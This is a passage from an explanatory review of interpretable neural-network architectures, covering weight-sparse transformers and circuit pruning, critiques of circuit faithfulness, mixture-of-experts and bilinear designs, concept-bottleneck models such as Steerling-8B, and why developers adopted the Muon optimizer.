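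The zeros also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make most of them nonzero and break the constraint. A neuron needs one nonzero weight to read a feature stored in a single coordinate and ten to read a feature spread over ten, so the constraint encourages features to line up with coordinates.

### How the weights stay sparse during training

Most of the OpenAI models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, and they learned from Python code written by other language models. At each training step, AdamW proposes a change $\Delta_t$ to a weight matrix, and the algorithm then keeps only the $k_t$ entries with the largest absolute values:

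$$W_{t+1}=\text{Top}_{k_t}(W_t+\Delta_t)$$

After each step, training keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, much as the Sparse Transformer's TopK does with activations. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. AdamW still computes gradients and running averages for all the weights, so a weight at zero can return if one step makes it larger than the smallest weight kept.

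Training starts with a dense model. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Sparser models need larger steps, so the learning rate includes a factor of one over the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Cutting a dense matrix to one nonzero weight in 100 therefore multiplies this factor by 10. Without this adjustment, gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights had no benefit.

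Two other choices make the circuits cleaner. First, only a quarter of the activations can be nonzero at each point where the model reads, computes or writes. This limit is milder than in the Sparse Transformer, and a stricter one worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size. Second, the models have one dense table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

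### How pruning isolates a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task. A node is a single neuron, a single coordinate inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

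Each node gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$, and stays in the circuit if that number is positive. The pruning algorithm replaces the activation $x_i$ of every other node with its average $\bar x_i$ over the training text:

$$x_i\leftarrow m_ix_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \tau_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, while the model's weights stay fixed. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. A final search finds the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of $e^{-0.15}\approx 86\%$.

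### A complete circuit for closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. In the task, the string opens with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and nine edges:

| Part | Reads coordinate | Writes to coordinate | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-quote neuron, layer 0 | 207 | 985 and 460 | 3 |
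| Single-quote neuron, layer 0 | 205 | 985 and 460 | 3 |
| Attention key, layer 10 | 985 | none | 1 |
| Attention value, layer 10 | 460 | 83 | 2 |

The opening token's embedding sets coordinate 207 or 205, depending on the type of quote, which activates the matching neuron. Both neurons push coordinate 985 in the same direction, so it indicates an opening quote of either type. They push coordinate 460 in opposite directions, so it is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

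At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening quote. It scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by that token's key. The query is a positive constant, and the key comes from coordinate 985, so the opening quote gets a high score. If it scored 6 and 19 other tokens scored 0, the softmax would give it $e^6/(e^6+19)$ of the head's attention, or over 95%. The head then copies the value from coordinate 460 into coordinate 83 at the current position. A positive number there makes `")` more likely, and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

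The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges in total, so someone tracing them without knowing the task would have only 32 others to rule out. Coordinate 83 also keeps its meaning on ordinary training text, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, and not every node is this consistent.

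Other circuits are messier. One model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checking whether the average is high enough. The main parts of this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and some parts that the researchers left out have another 1,217. Even so, the researchers used their account of the circuit to correctly predict two kinds of error. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can make the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list dilutes the average until the model closes it only once. The long lists also caused errors in the unpruned model and in similarly capable dense models.

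### Circuit size, capability and compute

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model. Part of this difference comes from counting edges. If 30 nodes feed another 30, a dense model has 900 edges between them, while a model with one in 100 weights nonzero has about nine, even if its nodes are no easier to understand. Comparing node counts would better measure how much a person has to interpret.

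The nine-edge circuit is also unusually small. In the models that Gao and colleagues used to study scaling, which had 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, average circuit size ranged from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed width makes its circuits smaller but its loss higher. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and there are more possible places for them. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

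Widening a model adds only zeros, but current hardware still spends time multiplying by them. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores, which multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and only about 60 trillion on its other cores. The Tensor Cores can't skip zeros scattered through a block. The other cores can, but they are so much slower that Gao and colleagues found them faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. A model with 400 million weights, of which 4 million are nonzero, therefore takes about as long to run on Tensor Cores as a dense model with 400 million weights. If it predicts only as well as a dense model with 4 million weights, it takes about 100 times as long to run as that smaller model for the same quality of prediction.

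The training algorithm also has to compute the gradient for every weight to find out which zero weights should become nonzero again, and AdamW has to store its running averages for every weight. Many neurons stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce this inefficiency considerably. But connecting arbitrary pairs of neurons takes extra wiring on any chip, so they expect weight-sparse models to remain less efficient than dense ones. They don't expect developers to train frontier models this way.

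### Do the circuits match the model's own computation?

Drori (2026) challenged the pruning method in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February post on the forum LessWrong. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop.

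The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Because Drori counted nodes, the advantage can't come only from fewer edges per node. However, the models weren't matched for pretraining loss or number of nonzero weights.

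The circuits also looked interpretable, but four tests suggested that they didn't match what the full model was doing:

- **A meaningless task.** Drori required the model to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes.
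- **Attention.** In the full model, one attention head looked back at the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to all tokens, and got the right answer only because the remaining value nodes were nearly silent on everything except names.
- **Changed roles.** One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.
- **New inputs.** Drori pruned a model using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit could solve these by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found the second rule. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been using that rule.

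Pruning can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. If one node pushes an answer up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5, they cancel in the full model, but deleting the second leaves a net push of 5 towards that answer. Normalisation layers can also amplify the remaining nodes. If pruning shrinks the residual stream to a tenth of its size, the next normalisation layer multiplies it by ten, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised more like the full model in one case but less like it in another.

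Unlike OpenAI's method, Drori's sets deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This made most circuits smaller, but Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful ones. That would have taken about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori also stresses that the results expose a flaw in the pruning algorithm and provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising.

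One commenter on the post called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change their behaviour "very crisp". This commenter's own experiments had generally found smaller circuits when the values of deleted nodes were replaced with averages rather than zeros. Another commenter had seen similar problems in related work and proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary would choose which nodes outside the circuit to delete to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of deletions would fail this test.

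Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits weren't fully faithful. They found that deleting a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task. This shows that the circuit's nodes matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one. The bracket-counting account has better support, because its prediction about long lists held in the unpruned model.

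### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights in the full model, without pruning it. They asked whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text the model was trained on.

Their pipeline sets one MLP weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads the passages containing these tokens and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight matters. One function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

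To score a function *f*, the pipeline deletes the weight everywhere except where *f* is true, and measures how much of the damage this undoes. It then does the reverse, keeping the weight only where *f* is false:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

$$\text{score}=\min(\text{recovery},\,1-\text{inverse})$$

Here $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ are the losses with it kept only where *f* is true or false. Suppose the loss is 0.0010 above $L_0$ when the weight is deleted everywhere, 0.0001 above when it is kept only where *f* is true, and 0.0008 above when it is kept only where *f* is false. Then recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least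 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. AutoInterp scores are based on when a unit activates, whereas this score is based on when a weight affects the model's predictions.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. "Robust" means the average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
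| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The choice of language model changed the percentages by up to 30 points but not the ranking. Much of the gap may come from how strongly single weights affect the output. In a dense model, deleting one weight among millions usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to separate from noise. The sparse models had many more weights with large effects, and about a quarter of those were robustly interpretable. The models also weren't matched for loss, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference would remain between equally capable models.

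A neuron's weights can reveal distinctions that aren't visible in its activations. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.

The result also depends on what the functions can express. For one weight, which discourages the model from closing a string too early, the best function scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. These Python functions can't easily detect meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the pipeline probably misses some interpretable weights. Even a perfect function would predict only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

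### Bridges to an existing dense model

Dense models take much less compute to run than sparse ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are pairs of simple maps placed before every attention block and MLP. One map in each pair converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back.

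The bridges are trained to convert activations accurately. Training also uses hybrid models, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and it penalises any difference between a hybrid's predictions and those of the original dense model. This penalty is meant to make the two models agree at every stage of the computation, not only in their final answers. With *L* possible crossing points, there are about $2^L$ ways to switch back and forth, so the researchers trained only on hybrids that switch once.

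The researchers can then edit a readable coordinate in the sparse model and carry the edit over to the dense one. If the coordinate has value *a* now and would have value *a′* in the other case, they change the dense activations by

$$\Delta h_{\text{dense}}=\alpha\,(a'-a)\,g$$

where *g* is the direction that the bridge assigns to the coordinate, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

They tested two such edits on a four-layer dense model. Changing the quote-type coordinate from double to single sharply raised the model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. Editing a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply. Both edits show that the bridge found a direction that influences the right behaviour, but not that the dense model computes that behaviour with the same circuit. The researchers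 picked both coordinates by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

### Adding sparsity after training

Deleting weights from a trained model doesn't seem to be enough to make it more interpretable. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image classifiers and retrained them to recover accuracy. Zhang then extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, with safeguards against the normalisation problem, and compared circuits that reproduced their own model's decisions equally well. Circuits from the 70% and 90% pruned models had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, than the dense model's circuits, but no fewer nodes. The average dense circuit contained 15.0% of all nodes, and the pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the main comparison. This confirms that edge counts alone can be misleading. The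 result may not apply to OpenAI's language models, which were much sparser and were trained to be sparse from the start.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximate each dense matrix as a product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$. This creates new units between *A* and *B*, each reading from a few coordinates and writing to a few others. Exact dense factorizations of the same matrix gave circuits with more edges, so the sparsity itself helps.

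Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse ones gave a loss of 3.90. Retraining only the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training the sparse model from scratch used 2.9 billion. Deleting the converted model's circuits reduced performance on all four tasks, while deleting the circuits of the model trained from scratch did little or no harm on two of them.

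This isn't a full test of OpenAI's approach, because only about 68% of the weights in both models were zero. At that level, a neuron that reads a 768-coordinate stream still has roughly 240 input weights, far too many to trace by hand. Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and again got circuits with fewer edges than other methods. They have much less evidence that people can understand the new units. Of the six units they examined from a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

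Another approach makes attention sparse and leaves the weights dense. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every link between two tokens in an attention head. They fine-tune the model to open as few gates as possible without letting the loss exceed a set limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and the open model OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Circuits for specific tasks had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

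The loss limit for OLMo was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original model. By the same rule of thumb, making up that difference would take about 40% more training compute, far less than sparse weights require. But the method only clarifies how information moves between tokens. Each MLP neuron still has thousands of connections, and Draye and colleagues rely on separately trained transcoders to find the features that the remaining links carry.

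## Architectures built from separable parts

In weight-sparse models, training determines which connections remain. Three other designs fix part of the structure before training. Mixture-of-experts layers divide an MLP into smaller networks, bilinear MLPs use an operation simple enough to analyse from the weights alone, and concept-bottleneck models pass information through named concepts. Of the three, mixture-of-experts models are supported by the most evidence. Neurons in these models seem more readable than ordinary ones, but a whole expert usually handles many unrelated topics. The evidence for the other two designs comes mostly from their developers.

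### How experts could separate concepts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the MLP with *N* smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks *k* of them for each token:

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The router gives each expert a score, keeps the *k* highest scores and turns them into weights $g_i$ that usually sum to 1. Developers use mixture-of-experts layers because they let a model store far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

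*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* points out that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which every neuron of the unselected experts is zero. When the router selects eight of 128 experts, this sets 94% of the neurons to zero. If the router sends French text to one expert and text about dogs to another, the two features use different neurons.

But ordinary training doesn't require the router to divide the work in this way. It learns whichever division lowers the loss, and each selected expert can be as dense inside as an ordinary MLP. The selected experts also add their outputs to the same residual stream.

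### Monet and MoE-X

If experts share topics because there are too few of them, more experts should help. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built layers with 262,144 experts. To save memory, each layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and every pairing counts as an expert:

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_ix+b_i)+b'_j$$

The router chooses input and output halves separately and multiplies their weights. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, expert 147,040 responds to chemical formulas such as SO₂.

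On eight benchmarks, this version of Monet averaged 0.503 with 4.1 billion parameters, and a version that splits the experts differently averaged 0.511. An ordinary model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, averaged 0.520.

The experts are less separate than their number suggests. If we leave out the biases and use a single set of routing weights, $g_i$ for input halves and $g'_j$ for output halves, the layer's output factorises:

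$$\sum_{i,j}g_i\,g'_j\,V_j\,\sigma(U_ix)=\Big(\sum_j g'_jV_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_ix)\Big)$$

The layer blends the chosen input halves into one vector, then passes it through a blend of the chosen output halves. Monet repeats this with several sets of routing weights, but all 262,144 experts are still built from the same 1,024 halves.

MoE-X, from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, has only eight experts per layer and is designed to keep few neurons active in each. It uses ReLU inside the experts, and its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates how many neurons will be active from the mean and variance of each expert's weights, without running the expert.

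The paper compared these designs on chess games, each with the same number of active parameters per token. The table gives the coverage scores (for single neurons) and reconstruction scores (for all neurons together) mentioned earlier.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
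| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet scored below the dense model, although this test measured its neurons, not its experts. MoE-X had barely better coverage than the standard MoE. In reconstruction, its special router added only 0.011 to the gain from ReLU.

Part of the MoE models' advantage over the dense model may come from having more neurons. The standard MoE and MoE-X each have 16,384 neurons in the layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model, so the search for the best neuron has four times as many candidates in them. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model.

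On ordinary text, neurons in a small MoE-X model had AutoInterp scores about as high as those of SAE features from GPT-2. The MoE-X model had lower perplexity than GPT-2 (19.4 compared with 22.8), but it used more parameters per token (180 million compared with 124 million).

### Are ordinary experts already readable?

Many large language models are already mixtures of experts (MoE), so a special design would be unnecessary if their parts were readable. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested neurons in 12 MoE and dense models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code, they trained probes that could use only a few neurons.

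Probes that used a single neuron from an MoE expert often did nearly as well as probes that used many, while single-neuron probes on dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size doesn't explain the gap. Models that selected a smaller share of their experts did best.

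However, the method favours MoE models because it uses the best expert in the whole model for each concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models tested, has 6,144 experts to choose from, whereas a dense model has only one MLP per layer.

The probes also see only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so the router may already have filtered out many tokens unrelated to the concept. If 90% of the remaining tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that labeled every token as an example would get an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The results therefore show that a router and a neuron together can pick out a concept, which is weaker than showing that the neuron is monosemantic.

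Whole experts look less monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert, and most labels predicted their expert's activity with an F1 score above 0.8. But *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied the same labelling method in a stricter test, where it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.31 on OLMoE.

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 in the first test, where half the examples are positive, and 0.26 in the second, where 15% are. The first test also has the same weakness as the SoLU test, because it drew its positive examples from each expert's strongest activations.

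For each expert, Lasy and colleagues also took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted all of these features into about 50 topics. An expert's 20 features covered about 11 topics on average, compared with one for a perfectly specialised expert and about 17 under random assignment. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

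Unrelated topics may end up sharing an expert because they seldom occur together and so interfere little with each other. Training also usually pushes the router to use all experts equally, which can spread a single topic over many of them.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, seem to contradict this. They trained SAEs on the outputs of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An SAE's encoder is linear up to its final thresholding, so an active feature's value splits exactly into contributions from the selected experts:

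$$f=b+\sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\big(w\cdot E_i(x)\big)$$

where *w* and *b* are the feature's encoder weights and bias. In one layer, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, although the largest routing weight averaged only 23%. Between 85% and 93% of features, depending on the layer, had just one or two experts with an overall share of at least 20%.

Both findings can be true because each SAE has about a million features and each layer has 128 experts, so a feature can come mainly from one expert while that expert supplies thousands of features. Zhuo and colleagues did find some common themes, including one expert devoted mostly to Java and another to front-end web code. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that neurons specialised in different domains overlap, and argues that looking only at whole experts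 misses part of the specialisation.

Another option is to follow a token through several layers. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) grouped tokens that shared a top expert in each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning.

To find out why, they clustered tokens separately by the part of the residual stream that the router can read and by the part it can't. At least 95% of both kinds of cluster were interpretable, so interpretability doesn't distinguish the two parts. But clusters from the part the router can read had 4.3 distinct tokens per sample of ten, compared with 1.1 for clusters from the other part, which mostly grouped copies of the same token. A path through the experts can help explain one prediction, but with 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible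 nine-layer paths, too many to list.

### Giving each expert its own output

Even if the neurons inside experts are readable, their outputs blend in the residual stream. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, prevented this within each layer. Each of their 768 experts reads the whole stream but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates:

$$y_i=\begin{cases}g_i(x)\,E_i(x) & \text{if the router selects expert } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

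The router selects 38 experts per token. A language model tested the output coordinates by describing each one from its strongest activations and then rating how well the description fitted new examples. The specificity score is $(r-q)/(1-q)$, where *r* is that rating and *q* is the rating for another coordinate's description. A score of 0 means both descriptions were rated equally.

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
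|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Wide experts | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

In the dense model, the output coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions. This supports the earlier suspicion that single residual-stream coordinates mean little in ordinary models. The wide-expert coordinates scored about as well as features from an SAE trained on the dense model's outputs (0.489). Herbst and colleagues measured neurons before the experts mixed them into an output, so the standard MoE's low score doesn't contradict their results.

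The comparison used one trained model of each kind and only strong activations. Each wide-expert coordinate is also zero on about 95% of tokens, so sparsity alone may explain some of the improvement. Testing a dense model that keeps only its 38 largest output coordinates would help show how much.

A readable coordinate may also have little effect on the output. After "A right angle is 90", the model gave "degrees" a probability of 0.715. Mankash and colleagues traced a path through four coordinates with labels such as "measurement numbers". Setting all four to zero lowered the probability only to 0.670, so the prediction depended mostly on other parts of the computation.

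The wide-expert model did about as much arithmetic per token as the dense one and ran at 98% of its speed. But its loss was 9% higher than the standard MoE's. If loss falls with compute as assumed earlier, the wide-expert model would need about 5.5 times as much training compute to match the standard MoE. The standard MoE had a third more parameters and did 3% more arithmetic, which may explain part of the difference in loss.

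### Bilinear MLPs

Experts divide a layer but keep the nonlinearity, which makes it hard to tell from the weights alone what a neuron will do. A bilinear MLP removes the nonlinearity and multiplies two linear functions of the input:

$$h=(Wx)\odot(Vx),\qquad y=Dh$$

A bilinear MLP is the gated MLP used in many recent models, but without the nonlinearity in its gate. It has the same number of weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with proposing it for interpretability in 2023.

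Every output is now a weighted sum of products of two inputs. If $w_j$ and $v_j$ are the two sets of input weights for neuron *j*, output *k* is

$$y_k=x^{\top}B_kx,\qquad B_k=\tfrac12\sum_j D_{kj}\,(w_jv_j^{\top}+v_jw_j^{\top})$$

Stacking the matrices $B_k$ gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, that describes the layer completely. Researchers can find the eigenvectors of each $B_k$, which are the input directions that contribute independently to output $k$.

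Suppose $x_1$ is 1 for French text and $x_2$ is 1 for text that mentions a dog. A neuron with $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$ computes $x_1x_2$, which is 1 only for French text about a dog. Its matrix and the corresponding eigenvector expansion are

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). We know what the layer does on every possible input without running it on any text.

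But the right-hand side also describes a different layer, in which two neurons compute $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$ and the output subtracts the second from the first. This layer gives the same output as the original on every input, even though its neurons mix French and dogs. Removing the nonlinearity therefore also removes the axes that made it natural to ask what a single neuron means. The eigenvectors replace those axes, but they needn't match concepts either, and here they stand for "French plus dog" and "French minus dog".

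*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that bilinear MLPs perform competitively. In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, it found interpretable low-rank structure, meaning that a few eigenvectors account for most of an output. *Weight-based Decomposition* found that weight decay and noisy training made the features look more interpretable, so training matters as well as architecture.

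Neither result shows how legible a bilinear model is compared with an ordinary model at equal loss. The chess study included a gated design labeled bilinear, which had a coverage of 0.255, compared with 0.356 for the dense model. But that design keeps a nonlinearity in its gate, and the study scored neurons instead of eigenvectors.

Analysing exact weights can also take a lot of work. A bilinear layer with 768 inputs and outputs has one matrix per output, each with 768 eigenvectors. That makes about 590,000 eigenvectors, so researchers have to choose which outputs to study. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and the normalisation between them isn't bilinear.

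### Passing information through named concepts

In all these designs, researchers still have to work out what each part means. A concept-bottleneck model instead starts with a list of named concepts. Each training example is labeled with the concepts it contains, and for each concept, an extra loss term trains one number inside the model to match the label. The model then computes its output from those numbers.

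In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model of this kind. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company had to generate the concept labels automatically. Its pipeline extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled chunks of text totalling more than a trillion tokens. The annotator's accuracy therefore limits how accurate the concept names can be.

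The concept module comes after the last transformer layer and represents that layer's output *h* as a sum of three parts:

$$h=\sum_i c_ie_i+\sum_j u_jf_j+r$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of a named concept with direction $e_i$, $u_j$ is the value of a concept that the model learns without labels, with direction $f_j$, and *r* is a residual. Because the unembedding is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from these parts. Guide Labs reports in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) that the unlabelled concepts include British spelling and broken Unicode.

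Guide Labs claims in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". But information can bypass the named concepts through the unlabelled concepts and the residual. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), the model computes the residual by removing the concept information from *h*, then adds that information back to the residual. If the model keeps the whole residual, the sum equals *h* no matter how little the named concepts capture, so an exact split doesn't show that they matter.

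Guide Labs' software documentation calls the residual a "small correction term", and its technical report claims that larger models send more of each prediction through concepts. A direct test would be to remove the residual and the unlabelled concepts and measure how much the loss rises.

Most of the model's computation also happens before the bottleneck. The concept module has 4% of the parameters, and adding it doesn't make the transformer layers that detect concepts any easier to interpret. For example, the module can show that "legal contract" raised a word's score, but not how the model recognised a contract.

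Information can also leak through the value of a named concept. Suppose "French" should be 1 for French text, but the model outputs 0.8 when the text mentions a dog and 1.0 otherwise. With a cutoff of 0.5, the concept is still perfectly accurate, but its value also reveals whether the text mentions a dog. The concept loss discourages this, but training may still produce it if the extra information improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the small penalty.

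In Steerling-8B, a single value can only strengthen or weaken one fixed direction, but several values can combine to produce other directions. Suppose the direction for "French" is (1, 0) and the direction for "formal" is (1, 1). Lowering the first value by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 changes the sum by (0, 0.1), which could represent something unrelated to either name. The model has over 33,000 concepts and a stream of perhaps a few thousand dimensions, so many such combinations are possible. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 and measuring the rise in loss would indicate how much the model relies on these combinations.

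In a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, one critic objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The additive design partly addresses this objection because changing a concept's value changes the token scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the value represents what the concept's name suggests.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports an outside test of Steerling-8B in which researchers replaced the model's predicted concept values with chosen ones. They also tested other methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded overall that such methods couldn't correct the models' errors. The researchers describe Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts as medical, but Guide Labs says its concepts come from web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. If most of the concepts had little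 to do with the test questions, the result may understate what this kind of editing can do.

The evidence on how much the concept module reduces performance comes from Guide Labs itself. It claims that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Those models differ from Steerling-8B in their training data, and most of them predict the next token, so the gap doesn't isolate the module's effect. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module, and reports a small drop in performance that doesn't grow with scale.

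## Whether AI developers would adopt interpretable designs

AI developers change how they train large models when the change saves enough compute, and the optimizer Muon is the clearest recent example. Su (2025) recalls in *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* that most practitioners used Adam before 2025. Its rivals had worked poorly on larger models, needed elaborate tuning, or improved training too little to justify a switch. Less than a year after its release, Muon was becoming the usual choice for training language models in industry. Developers have given efficiency and stability as their reasons, not interpretability.

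### Why Muon spread

Muon was first tested on fairly small language models. Many researchers, including Su, doubted that it would work on commercial models, partly because it is harder to split across many chips. Adam can update each weight on the chip that stores it, but Muon orthogonalizes each update, which requires the whole matrix. Engineers soon developed variants that dealt with this problem. In a February 2025 test on a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW needed to reach the same performance.

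That July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a Muon-trained model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion on each token. Moonshot had to add a step that limits attention scores, which could otherwise grow large enough to destabilise training. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) also lists DeepSeek V4 among the models trained with Muon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish which optimizers they use for their largest models, so it's hard to say how widely they use Muon.

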